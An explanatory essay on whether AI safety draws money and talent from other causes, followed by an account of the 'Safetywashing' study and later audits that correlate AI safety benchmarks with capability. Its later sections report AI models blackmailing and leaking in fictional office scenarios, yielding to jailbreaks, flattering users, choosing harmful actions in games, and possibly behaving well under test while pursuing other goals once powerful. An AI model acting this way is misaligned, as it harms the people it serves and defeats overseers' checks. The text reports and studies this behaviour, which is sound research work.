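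His charitable grants were separate. The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Researchers who had counted on the money had to find other support or stop work, and the bankruptcy estate later asked some organisations to return what they had received. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on catastrophic risks while it worked out how to respond.

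The collapse is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether these causes compete for money. Funding for both AI safety and global health had fallen by 2024, according to figures in Jacco's post. If safety funding mainly came at the expense of global health, the sudden loss of a large safety funder should have increased global health funding. This test is imperfect because Open Philanthropy may have used money meant for other causes to rescue some of the stranded researchers. But the pattern suggests that funding for these causes rises and falls together when they depend on the same few wealthy donors.

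### Pledges from the AI boom

The next fortunes come largely from AI. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand AI's dangers. By late September 2026, according to reporting that Manifund cites, it had announced $815 million in specific commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, less than 1% of the $25 billion.

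Only part of the $815 million is for AI safety. In June, the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber defences, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. It had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. Within this foundation, AI safety competes most directly with medical research. Without OpenAI's commercial success, though, there would be far less money for either.

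Anthropic's pledges could be much larger. At the company's $2 trillion valuation on its first day of trading, the 5% of shares it has promised to a public-benefit fund would be worth about $100 billion. The founders have also promised 80% of their wealth. Some people at Anthropic supported other causes before they were rich. According to Moore, Dario Amodei pledged 10% of his income to charity as a student, and others newly wealthy from AI have given to GiveWell for years or are planning gifts to animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. Moore warned that nobody knew when the money would arrive or whether its owners would spend it according to the movement's principles. Manifund's list of funders has no separate entry for Anthropic's founders and staff, though they may give anonymously or through advisers.

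These donors are hard to account for in the calculation. An engineer who has always supported GiveWell and now gives half her Anthropic shares to AI safety may have taken that half from global health. But she would have had far less to give if she had never joined Anthropic, so global health can still gain from her career. Whether the world gains depends on the effects of her work at the company, which donation totals don't measure.

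Coefficient has begun to send some of its AI profits to global health. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it now donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its advice on AI policy does not affect its own wealth. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The shares could turn out to be worth much less, but if they keep their value, investments made for AI safety will also pay for mosquito nets.

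### Why a small total can still matter

Defenders of AI safety reply that the field is tiny compared with the AI industry. The $1.85 billion in grants for 2026 is about 0.2% of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments, though those commitments are spread over several years. Even including whatever laboratories spend on safety internally, far more money goes into building AI than into making it safe.

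That is a good argument for spending more on safety, but it doesn't show whether safety has drawn money away from other causes. AI safety competes for money with fields that depend on the same donors, not with data centres, and some of those fields are small. Moore's figures imply that effective altruist donors gave about $200 million to animal welfare in 2025, about half of it through Coefficient. If Coefficient moved $50 million from animals to AI, that would add about 5% to its 2026 AI budget but cut the movement's support for animals by a quarter.

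Global health could absorb the same loss more easily. Coefficient Giving notes in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the field has a deeper base of support, including the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies. Coefficient Giving's programme on effective giving and careers lacks similar support. A $5 million cut would have halved the programme's initial budget of $10 million a year, but would have been hard to notice in any total for AI safety funding.

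## Has AI safety drawn talent away from other work?

AI safety can crowd out talent more easily than money. A foundation can increase all its budgets at once, as Coefficient Giving reportedly did in 2026, but a researcher who works full-time on AI safety gives up other uses of that time. Lost talent is also harder to trace, because few people disclose which jobs they turned down.

### How people enter the field

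Many people first consider a career in AI safety because of 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers service. It publishes advice and runs a job board whose vacancies it describes as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. The board has included product engineering, prompt engineering and IT support jobs at the companies that train the most capable AI models. A reader looking for safety work could therefore end up improving a company's products.

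University groups and online courses reach more people but require less commitment. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022, and hundreds of them now work in AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*. That guide is machine-compiled, so its figures need checking. If they are roughly right, most people who take a course don't change career, and enrolments greatly overstate how much talent other fields lose. Prizes draw even less talent from other fields, since researchers can enter without leaving their jobs. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center paid out $274,000 for ideas about how to make an AI system report what it knows.

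The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview, describes MATS as the world's largest source of new AI safety researchers. Its fellows commit about three months to a project with an experienced mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. MATS had taken 446 fellows over four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied for that summer's fellowship, and MATS made about 120 offers. It is now moving to three fellowships a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. If each took 120 people, MATS alone would train 360 a year.

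Laboratories also hire directly and run their own fellowships. According to Longterm Wiki, over 40% of Anthropic's fellows get full-time jobs at the company.

### How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers had doubled from 300 to 600, and the number of people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work had grown from 100 to 500.

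McAleese counted staff at the organisations he could find that focused on AGI safety or contributed significantly to it. A reader thought he had missed dozens of organisations, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader named. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, another machine-compiled guide, 80,000 Hours counts "several thousand people" because it includes more researchers at laboratories and universities.

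All these figures are small compared with AI research as a whole, though nobody counts the whole field in the same way. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, most with several authors. If 20,000 different people wrote those papers, McAleese's 600 technical researchers would equal 3% of that conference's authors.

McAleese's figures also put a rough limit on the harm to other fields. If the AI safety workforce grew by 700 between 2022 and 2025, other fields together could not have lost many more than 700 workers to that growth, apart from any he failed to count. Some of the 700 would otherwise have worked in finance or on commercial AI, so the loss to medicine, poverty research or work on present harms must be smaller. But this limit covers only people who do safety work. It excludes engineers who joined a laboratory because of its reputation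 for safety and then worked on its chatbot, the group that critics of safety branding worry about most.

### Where fellows come from and where they go

MATS prefers people who are already close to the field. For its empirical research track in 2026, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills such as machine-learning engineering, and 15% from soft skills. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was in a distant field, so an epidemiologist with an excellent record could lose 40% of her research score. This makes a loss of talent from medicine less likely than a loss from other work that needs machine learning, including research on biased software.

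Most MATS fellows seem to stay in AI safety. In a 2024 survey for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of the 72 respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. But the respondents were 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, and people who had left the field had less reason to answer. If ten of the roughly 85 non-respondents had gone into capabilities research, the share among all alumni of those programmes would have been 7%.

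A MATS staff member has said that the programme's career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capability role, whereas the survey implied 56 to one. Even eight to one would be a good result for a programme meant to supply safety researchers. MATS now advertises that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

In a separate count of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, a researcher placed about 30 people (4.5%) at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams. He used AI tools and his own judgement, and considered the results only a rough guide. He also found that more than a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the programmes' own totals would count many people twice.

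*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* follows a small group of fellows who stayed on for further research, about 18 people judging by the percentages. Most had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety. By December 2024, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found a job. The programme therefore sent some people into universities and trained a few whom the field had no immediate use for.

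None of this shows what the fellows would have done without MATS. In the MATS alumni survey, one founder wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. A founder of the research group Timaeus thought something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. These are self-reports by people MATS had just helped a good deal, and they concern the organisations they founded more than the careers they left.

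MATS could learn more by following up with its own applicants. In summer 2026 it ranked applicants to the empirical track by score, and roughly the top 600 went through to the final stage. Applicants just above and just below that cutoff must have been very similar, so if MATS asked both groups two years later where they worked, the jobs of those it turned away would show roughly what the others would have done otherwise. If many of those turned away were in AI safety anyway, the fellowship took little talent from other fields. If most were training commercial models, it drew people away from commercial AI development. The critics would have evidence for their claim only if those applicants were working on problems such as malaria or discrimination.

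### Should worried people work at laboratories?

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run a training programme for newcomers to AI safety, thinks AGI laboratories are the wrong place for them. In February 2024 he gave four reasons in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. He doubts that the work can succeed, because engineers are making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world faster than safety researchers can invent general methods of containing them. The work can help the company commercially, since techniques for inspecting and aligning a model make it easier to turn into a product. Research on dangerous abilities may even give somebody the idea of building them. Employers under pressure from rivals can reassign safety staff to work they never signed up for. And a laboratory that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit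 idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

If Ellen is right about recruitment, other fields can lose more than one worker when a safety researcher joins a laboratory, because engineers who admire the researcher may leave other industries to build products there.

Ellen had earlier complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, and it removed one of the posts he had flagged because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Ellen wanted warnings on the rest. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that the board listed such jobs mainly because working at a laboratory could be the best career step for some readers, even in roles outside safety. In the article Hilton cited, 80,000 Hours advised readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen pointed out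 that anyone can click straight from the board to the application without reading the article. He believed that more than half of the board's users knew little about the possible problems, but cited no survey to support this. 80,000 Hours could check its web traffic to see how many applicants had read the article first.

A commenter on the post argued for taking the jobs, since companies may well build superintelligence whether or not people who worry about it take part. If a worried researcher turns down a safety job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less motivated, and the safetywashing will continue almost as before. Colleagues also influence each other, so an organisation that employs worried, persuasive people should become more careful. The commenter extended the argument to capability jobs. An engineer building the models sees more of what the company is doing, and managers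 can't dismiss her fears as easily as those of a safety researcher.

This reply assumes that the replacement would be less worried, which is doubtful for safety jobs. MATS rejects about 17 of every 18 applicants, and most of the extension fellows wanted laboratory jobs they didn't get. With so many candidates who care about safety, the next person on the list probably does too. One refusal would then do little harm to either the laboratory or safety. The assumption is more plausible for capability jobs, where most candidates presumably didn't apply out of fear.

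Ellen answered that people shouldn't decide one job at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending laboratories, the whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. If a laboratory has 20 safety posts and 100 suitable applicants, it can still fill every post when one applicant refuses. But if 90 refuse together, half the posts stay empty, and the laboratory finds it harder to claim it is careful. In the meantime, though, the models would be no less dangerous, and ten fewer people would be working on safety inside the laboratory.

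People on both sides also disagree about how to measure a programme's effect. One defence of MATS uses a hypothetical field of 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, capability researchers would outnumber safety researchers by seven to one instead of ten to one. That would be an improvement if safety depends on the ratio, but it may not be if safety depends on how much time remains before models become dangerous, because 500 more capability researchers would shorten that time.

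Some of this disagreement is about facts that laboratories could supply. Their hiring records would show who was second choice for each safety job, and whether that person cared as much as the person hired. Minutes and emails would show whether safety staff had ever delayed a launch or changed a model. Laboratories could also ask new engineers whether they would have come without the safety team. Ellen's case is weak if internal objections regularly change decisions and few engineers join because of the safety team, but he is probably right if safety staff rarely get their way and yet appear in every recruitment talk.

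### What people said when they left

When Ellen published his post, he said he knew of no researcher who had blown the whistle on a laboratory. The commenter expected people to do so once the danger was closer. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists eight people who left OpenAI in 2024 and voiced concern publicly, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who later testified to the US Senate.

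Jan Leike was the most senior safety researcher among them. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety culture and processes had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike was in a good position to know, since he had competed with product teams for the company's attention. He also had an interest in saying so, because department heads usually think their own department deserves more. His account is more credible because others described something similar. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, and Todor Markov feared that the company's charter could become a "smokescreen". However, the eight knew each other, so their judgements were not fully independent, and a list of people who left in protest leaves out anyone who was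 satisfied and stayed.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work. He had objected to OpenAI's priorities, not to doing safety research at an AI lab, and nobody went back to universities or to other causes as a result of his resignation.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic understood it but was trapped in a race to be first.

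His evidence about Anthropic itself is weaker than his posts suggest. He had worked there for only four months, and on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of data, not on safety. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had come to believe that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that he never said the safety work was fake, only that it was inadequate to the pressure around it.

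A single resignation can signal sincerity when it costs the person money. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and his criticism could only lower the value of the OpenAI shares he still held. But four months on one team is a short time to judge a company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and knows far more about its safety work, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

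Coxon's case also tests the commenter's claim that worried people are useful in capability jobs. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that within days the heads of rival laboratories were agreeing that development should slow. An outsider saying the same thing would probably have reached far fewer people. But before that he had spent three years helping to build the models, and a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Worried people may therefore not restrain a company while they work there.

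Some people also leave the companies and take their skills elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Kokotajlo started a group that forecasts how AI will develop. Counting them only as laboratory recruits would leave out how they later used that experience.

### Pay, computers or the safety label?

Safety branding doesn't seem to have brought Coxon into the AI industry. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, so he knew the fears about AI early, but OpenAI's GPT-3 model gave him what he called the "wow" moment. After studying mathematics at Cambridge, he tried trading commodities. He came to see AI as the most exciting opportunity on the planet, and in 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for people new to AI research. A friend tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of working on pretraining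 because it might be dangerous.

Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for paying more attention to safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He worked on pretraining at both companies, and had left the energy market three years earlier for other reasons. If most of Anthropic's recruits are like him, its safety branding mainly moves people between AI laboratories.

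AI laboratories draw mathematicians out of other fields whether or not they call the work safety. Coxon competed for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three of the six members of his team went on to work for AI laboratories. Universities were also losing people before safety became fashionable. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, and 71% did in 2022. Much of that increase came before Anthropic was founded, and it includes people who joined companies with no reputation for safety.

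Pay and computing power are two obvious explanations. Even MATS, a nonprofit, gives its autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month for computing and only $5,000 a month to live on, plus housing and meals. A university that wants to keep a researcher who studies large models has to provide computing power as well as a salary. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic's fellows receive $2,100 a week, or about $9,100 a month. A student choosing between the two programmes may prefer Anthropic's for reasons unrelated to its public image, such as pay.

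An investigator could isolate the effect of the safety label by studying people who had offers from two laboratories with similar pay and computing power but different reputations for safety. Their choices would show how much the label matters to recruits. To see whether the label draws people from outside the industry, the investigator would also have to find people who joined a laboratory with a safety reputation but would otherwise have refused to work for any AI company.

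Research on present harms could lose people in the same ways. The engineers who can audit hiring software or measure how well a speech recogniser works for different accents have the skills that MATS and the laboratories look for. Some probably leave for higher pay, and would have left even if no company had ever mentioned safety. The safety label is more likely to matter to a researcher who wants to protect the public and sees a funded fellowship on catastrophic risk but none on discrimination. She might apply even if discrimination worries her more. A funder could win her back by paying for a comparable fellowship on discrimination.

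## How can safety research be told from capability research?

A researcher on an AI safety fellowship can easily end up making models more capable, sometimes without realising it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a safety technique that also made chatbots more helpful.

Developers use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to train it indirectly. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they first train a separate "reward model" to imitate the ratings, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

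Suppose raters prefer a chatbot's refusal to give a recipe for poison over the recipe itself, and a correct tax calculation over a wrong one. The reward model learns from both choices in the same way, so the chatbot becomes less willing to help a poisoner and better at tax. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) lists better alignment with human intentions among the advantages it describes as indispensable for creating truly intelligent agents.

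The techniques that might come next have the same double effect. Delaney and colleagues describe several that researchers are exploring because people will struggle to rate answers they don't fully understand. In "debate", two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person picks the winner. Another idea is to train a powerful new system to imitate a team of a person and earlier AI systems. If these techniques work, people could supervise systems that know more than they do, and companies could continue improving their models after human raters can no longer keep up.

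### Safer than what?

More capable models have fewer random accidents, so almost any capability research improves safety in some respect. In *Safetywashing*, their 2024 study of safety tests, Ren and colleagues therefore look for differential safety progress, meaning technical progress that improves a system's safety more than its abilities. They compare AI with ordinary computing, where people can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as closely linked as ability and safety are in AI, a manufacturer could pass off work on faster chips as security research.

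Suppose a laboratory's past models gained three points on a truthfulness test for every point they gained on general exams. Its new model gains two points on the exams and six on truthfulness, as the laboratory should expect from greater ability alone. If the model had gained ten points on truthfulness, four of them would need another explanation, perhaps a new safety technique. The laboratory could accurately call the model its "most truthful model yet" in either case, but only the ten-point gain would show differential progress.

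Research can meet this standard and still make money. A technique that made a model slightly more capable and much harder to misuse would qualify, whatever the company's motive for funding it.

### Scoring ability and comparing it with safety

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety tests could reveal differential progress and which mostly measure general ability. Their method has three steps.

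The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this rescaling, benchmarks with widely spread scores would have counted for more than the others.

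Next, they reduced each model's 12 results to a single capability score using principal component analysis, a method for summarising many related measurements. The score is a weighted sum:

capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark, and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. The method chooses the weights that spread the models' scores as widely as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights equal to 1. Benchmarks whose results tend to agree with the others get larger weights. This weighted sum, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results on the 12 benchmarks. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model.

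The last step was to compare the capability scores with the models' results on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. This statistic ignores the size of the gaps between models and looks only at their order. If no two models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In this formula, *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on ability and its rank on safety. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of the models have ranks that differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. ρ ranges from −100%, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two orders match exactly.

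Ren and colleagues call the result a capabilities correlation. They set up every test so that a higher score meant a safer model. A positive correlation means that more capable models look safer, and a negative one means they look less safe. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and American students' scores on the SAT and ACT math exams, which measure much the same skill, have a correlation of 81.5%.

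The researchers also repeated the comparison using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, instead of general benchmark scores. This was a useful check because it didn't depend on which general benchmarks they chose.

### What the study found

About half of the safety tests had high correlations with ability. The table gives a selection of the results for chat models.

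| Safety test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understand long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
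| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests with a computer-generated ending | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests that people have disguised | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests that an AI has disguised | −42.8% | −22.5% |
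| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The tests whose scores correlate most strongly with capability tend to measure knowledge or understanding. ETHICS measures whether a model can identify moral considerations, which a capable system could do even if it acted unethically. MACHIAVELLI measures which actions a model takes in a game, and more capable models did worse on it. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

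MT-Bench is the test that comes closest to measuring what reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to improve, and its scores correlate with general ability about as strongly as the general benchmarks correlate with each other. Some of the best base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, even score higher on it than many chat models. A company could therefore improve its score on this "alignment" test just by training a larger model.

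Research on bias does better by this standard than research on human preferences. The correlations for Discrim-Eval and the ambiguous BBQ questions are below the 40% threshold, which suggests that larger models alone won't eliminate discrimination. These results count against treating bias as a lesser concern that better models will fix, as people who fear extinction sometimes do.

The study also gives an example of a company using the wrong test. BBQ includes a second set of questions whose answers are in the text, so a model that reads well will do well even if it is prejudiced. The test's designers included these questions for comparison, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with ability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety measure for its Gemma models. This is direct evidence for the mislabelling charge, though the company could have made an honest mistake.

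Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP tests knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, and correct answers lower a model's score. Its correlation with capability is −87.5%, which is as strong as a correlation of 87.5%. A company can't raise its WMDP score by building a more capable model, but an incompetent model will look very safe.

### How a calibration score can mislead

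The way researchers score a test sometimes makes it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to check a model's answer.

One common measure, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the model's confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. For the answer a model picks, the score is the sum of two parts:

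Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This version assumes that the model is equally confident in every answer. If its confidence varies, researchers calculate both parts at each level of confidence and average each part across the levels. The first part measures calibration. The second, called refinement, depends only on accuracy and becomes very small when a model is nearly always right.

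| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while Model B is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. Model B still has a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. A hospital that relied on Model B's 99% confidence would expect one wrong answer in 100 and get ten.

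Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The square root of the score's calibration part alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A company could therefore improve its Brier score by making its model more accurate, then advertise the gain as progress on calibration. The score still works for comparing two calibration techniques on the same model, because accuracy stays much the same.

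*Safetywashing* slightly overstates how well the narrower measure separates calibration from accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the measure's correlation with accuracy was 47.9%, above the paper's 40% threshold. It fell to −7% after a standard correction to the models' confidence.

### How far can the correlations be trusted?

The correlations are uncertain because the sample has only 26 models. By a standard approximation, the −31.4% for human jailbreaks has a margin of error from about −63% to 8%, so the true correlation could be zero. The 78.7% for MT-Bench is much more certain, at roughly 57% to 90%. These margins are probably too narrow, because they assume the models are independent, and eight of the 26 belong to the Qwen family. All 26 are open models from 2024 or earlier, which anyone can download. The main analysis left out closed models like those that OpenAI and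 Anthropic sell.

The choice of models can also change the result. The study reports similar findings for base models, but the jailbreak tests are an exception. For human jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. More capable base models were much easier to misuse, and the training that turned them into chatbots seems to have weakened that link. If so, this training made a real difference to safety, even though it also helps to sell chatbots.

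A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the study, raised a related objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have used more safety research in training them. Safety scores might then rise with capability because the safety work succeeded. The reader added that a company could lower a test's correlation with capability by choosing which models to include. The study's co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't show cause and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

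The post itself says that training techniques would ideally tie as many safety properties as possible to ability, so that every new model would automatically be safer. A very successful safety technique would therefore raise the correlations that the study treats as a warning, so a high correlation today can't show whether researchers wasted their time five years ago.

Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much scores change. If three models score 70.1, 70.2 and 70.3 in order of ability, the correlation is 100%, but the improvement is too small to advertise. Adamk largely accepted this. A check for safetywashing should therefore measure how many points a test score gains as models improve, as well as how closely the score follows ability.

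The researchers had a stake in some of the results because members of the group helped to create ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and HarmBench, the set of harmful requests behind the jailbreak results. The last three came out well, but ETHICS came out badly. So did ImageNet-A, an image test that two of the researchers had helped to build, which had a correlation of 97.9%. These two poor results make it less likely that the group designed the method to favor its own work.

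### Does a high correlation make a problem unimportant?

The post's title comes from Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake clever methods that don't. Adamk and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. They add that if AI systems begin to automate AI research, safety teams may have little computing power and shouldn't use it for goals that amount to making models smarter.

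This is sensible advice for dividing a safety budget, but a property can be important even if it improves with ability. A chatbot that invents drug doses endangers patients now, even if a more capable one would do so less often. The advice also relies on the test measuring the right thing. Many people who work on alignment fear that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour won't. It might behave well in every test and then pursue the wrong goal once it had real power. A test such as MT-Bench, which consists of 80 conversation questions, could not detect this.

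Ren and colleagues accept that current tests may miss such cases. Their disagreement with the alignment researchers they criticise is about what to do in the meantime. They call the theory behind much alignment research "counterproductive" as a guide, because its arguments did not predict which test results would correlate with ability. They want researchers to show by measurement that a problem is distinct from ability. An alignment researcher could reply that the most dangerous failures may be impossible to measure until it is too late.

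The correlations don't support such a sweeping verdict on alignment research, because they describe the tests and give little information about the projects that use them. GPQA, for example, was meant to help researchers find ways for experts to get truthful information from AI systems that know more than they do. Such a study would measure how often the expert reaches the right answer, and the model's own score on GPQA would be only part of the set-up. But a laboratory that reported that score as progress on supervision would be mislabelling it.

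### Does a low correlation make a test good?

*Safetywashing* says that a low correlation with ability doesn't show that a test is good. A test that scored models at random, for instance, would be useless even though its correlation with ability would be about zero.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found weaknesses that no correlation would reveal. Of these tests, 81% covered only risks that researchers already understood, 79% relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates, and 68% used single questions without follow-up. Only 36 tests distinguished between more and less severe harm. The reviewers sorted the tests by hand and treat their counts as approximate.

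A pass rate may reveal little about real use. In one example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful material. Those rates look similar, but people make the hateful requests nearly three times as often. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate. This calculation doesn't include how much damage each answer does.

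Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a worse flaw in R-Judge, a test in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. An agent is an AI system that can act by itself, for example by sending emails or running programs. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, beating five of the 21 models tested. As with calibration, the correlation with MMLU also depended heavily on the scoring. It was 76% for the main measure but only 16% for the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe.

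### What have newer tests found?

The audit by Wang and colleagues also comes closest to replicating the 2024 study. They measured ability by combining results from MMLU and GPQA, one of which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety test. They compared ability with whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, and whether they refused harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. In the office scenarios, Mistral-Large misbehaved in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

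| Safe behaviour | Correlation with ability, 21 models from 2024–25 | Correlation after adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −44% | −16% (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 8% | 34% (41 models) |

Wang and colleagues warn that both changes could be due to chance, and they call all their analyses exploratory. The jailbreak figures have the opposite sign to those in the 2024 study. This could mean developers now give their most capable models better protection, as the LessWrong reader predicted, but the two studies used different jailbreaks and models. It is safest to treat a capabilities correlation as specific to the models tested and the time of testing.

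Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

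They also found that, after adjusting for ability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaks, and 57% on jailbreaks. These figures are rough because each developer contributed only a few models. But they suggest that safety depends on developers' choices as well as on their models' capability, which would make differential progress possible.

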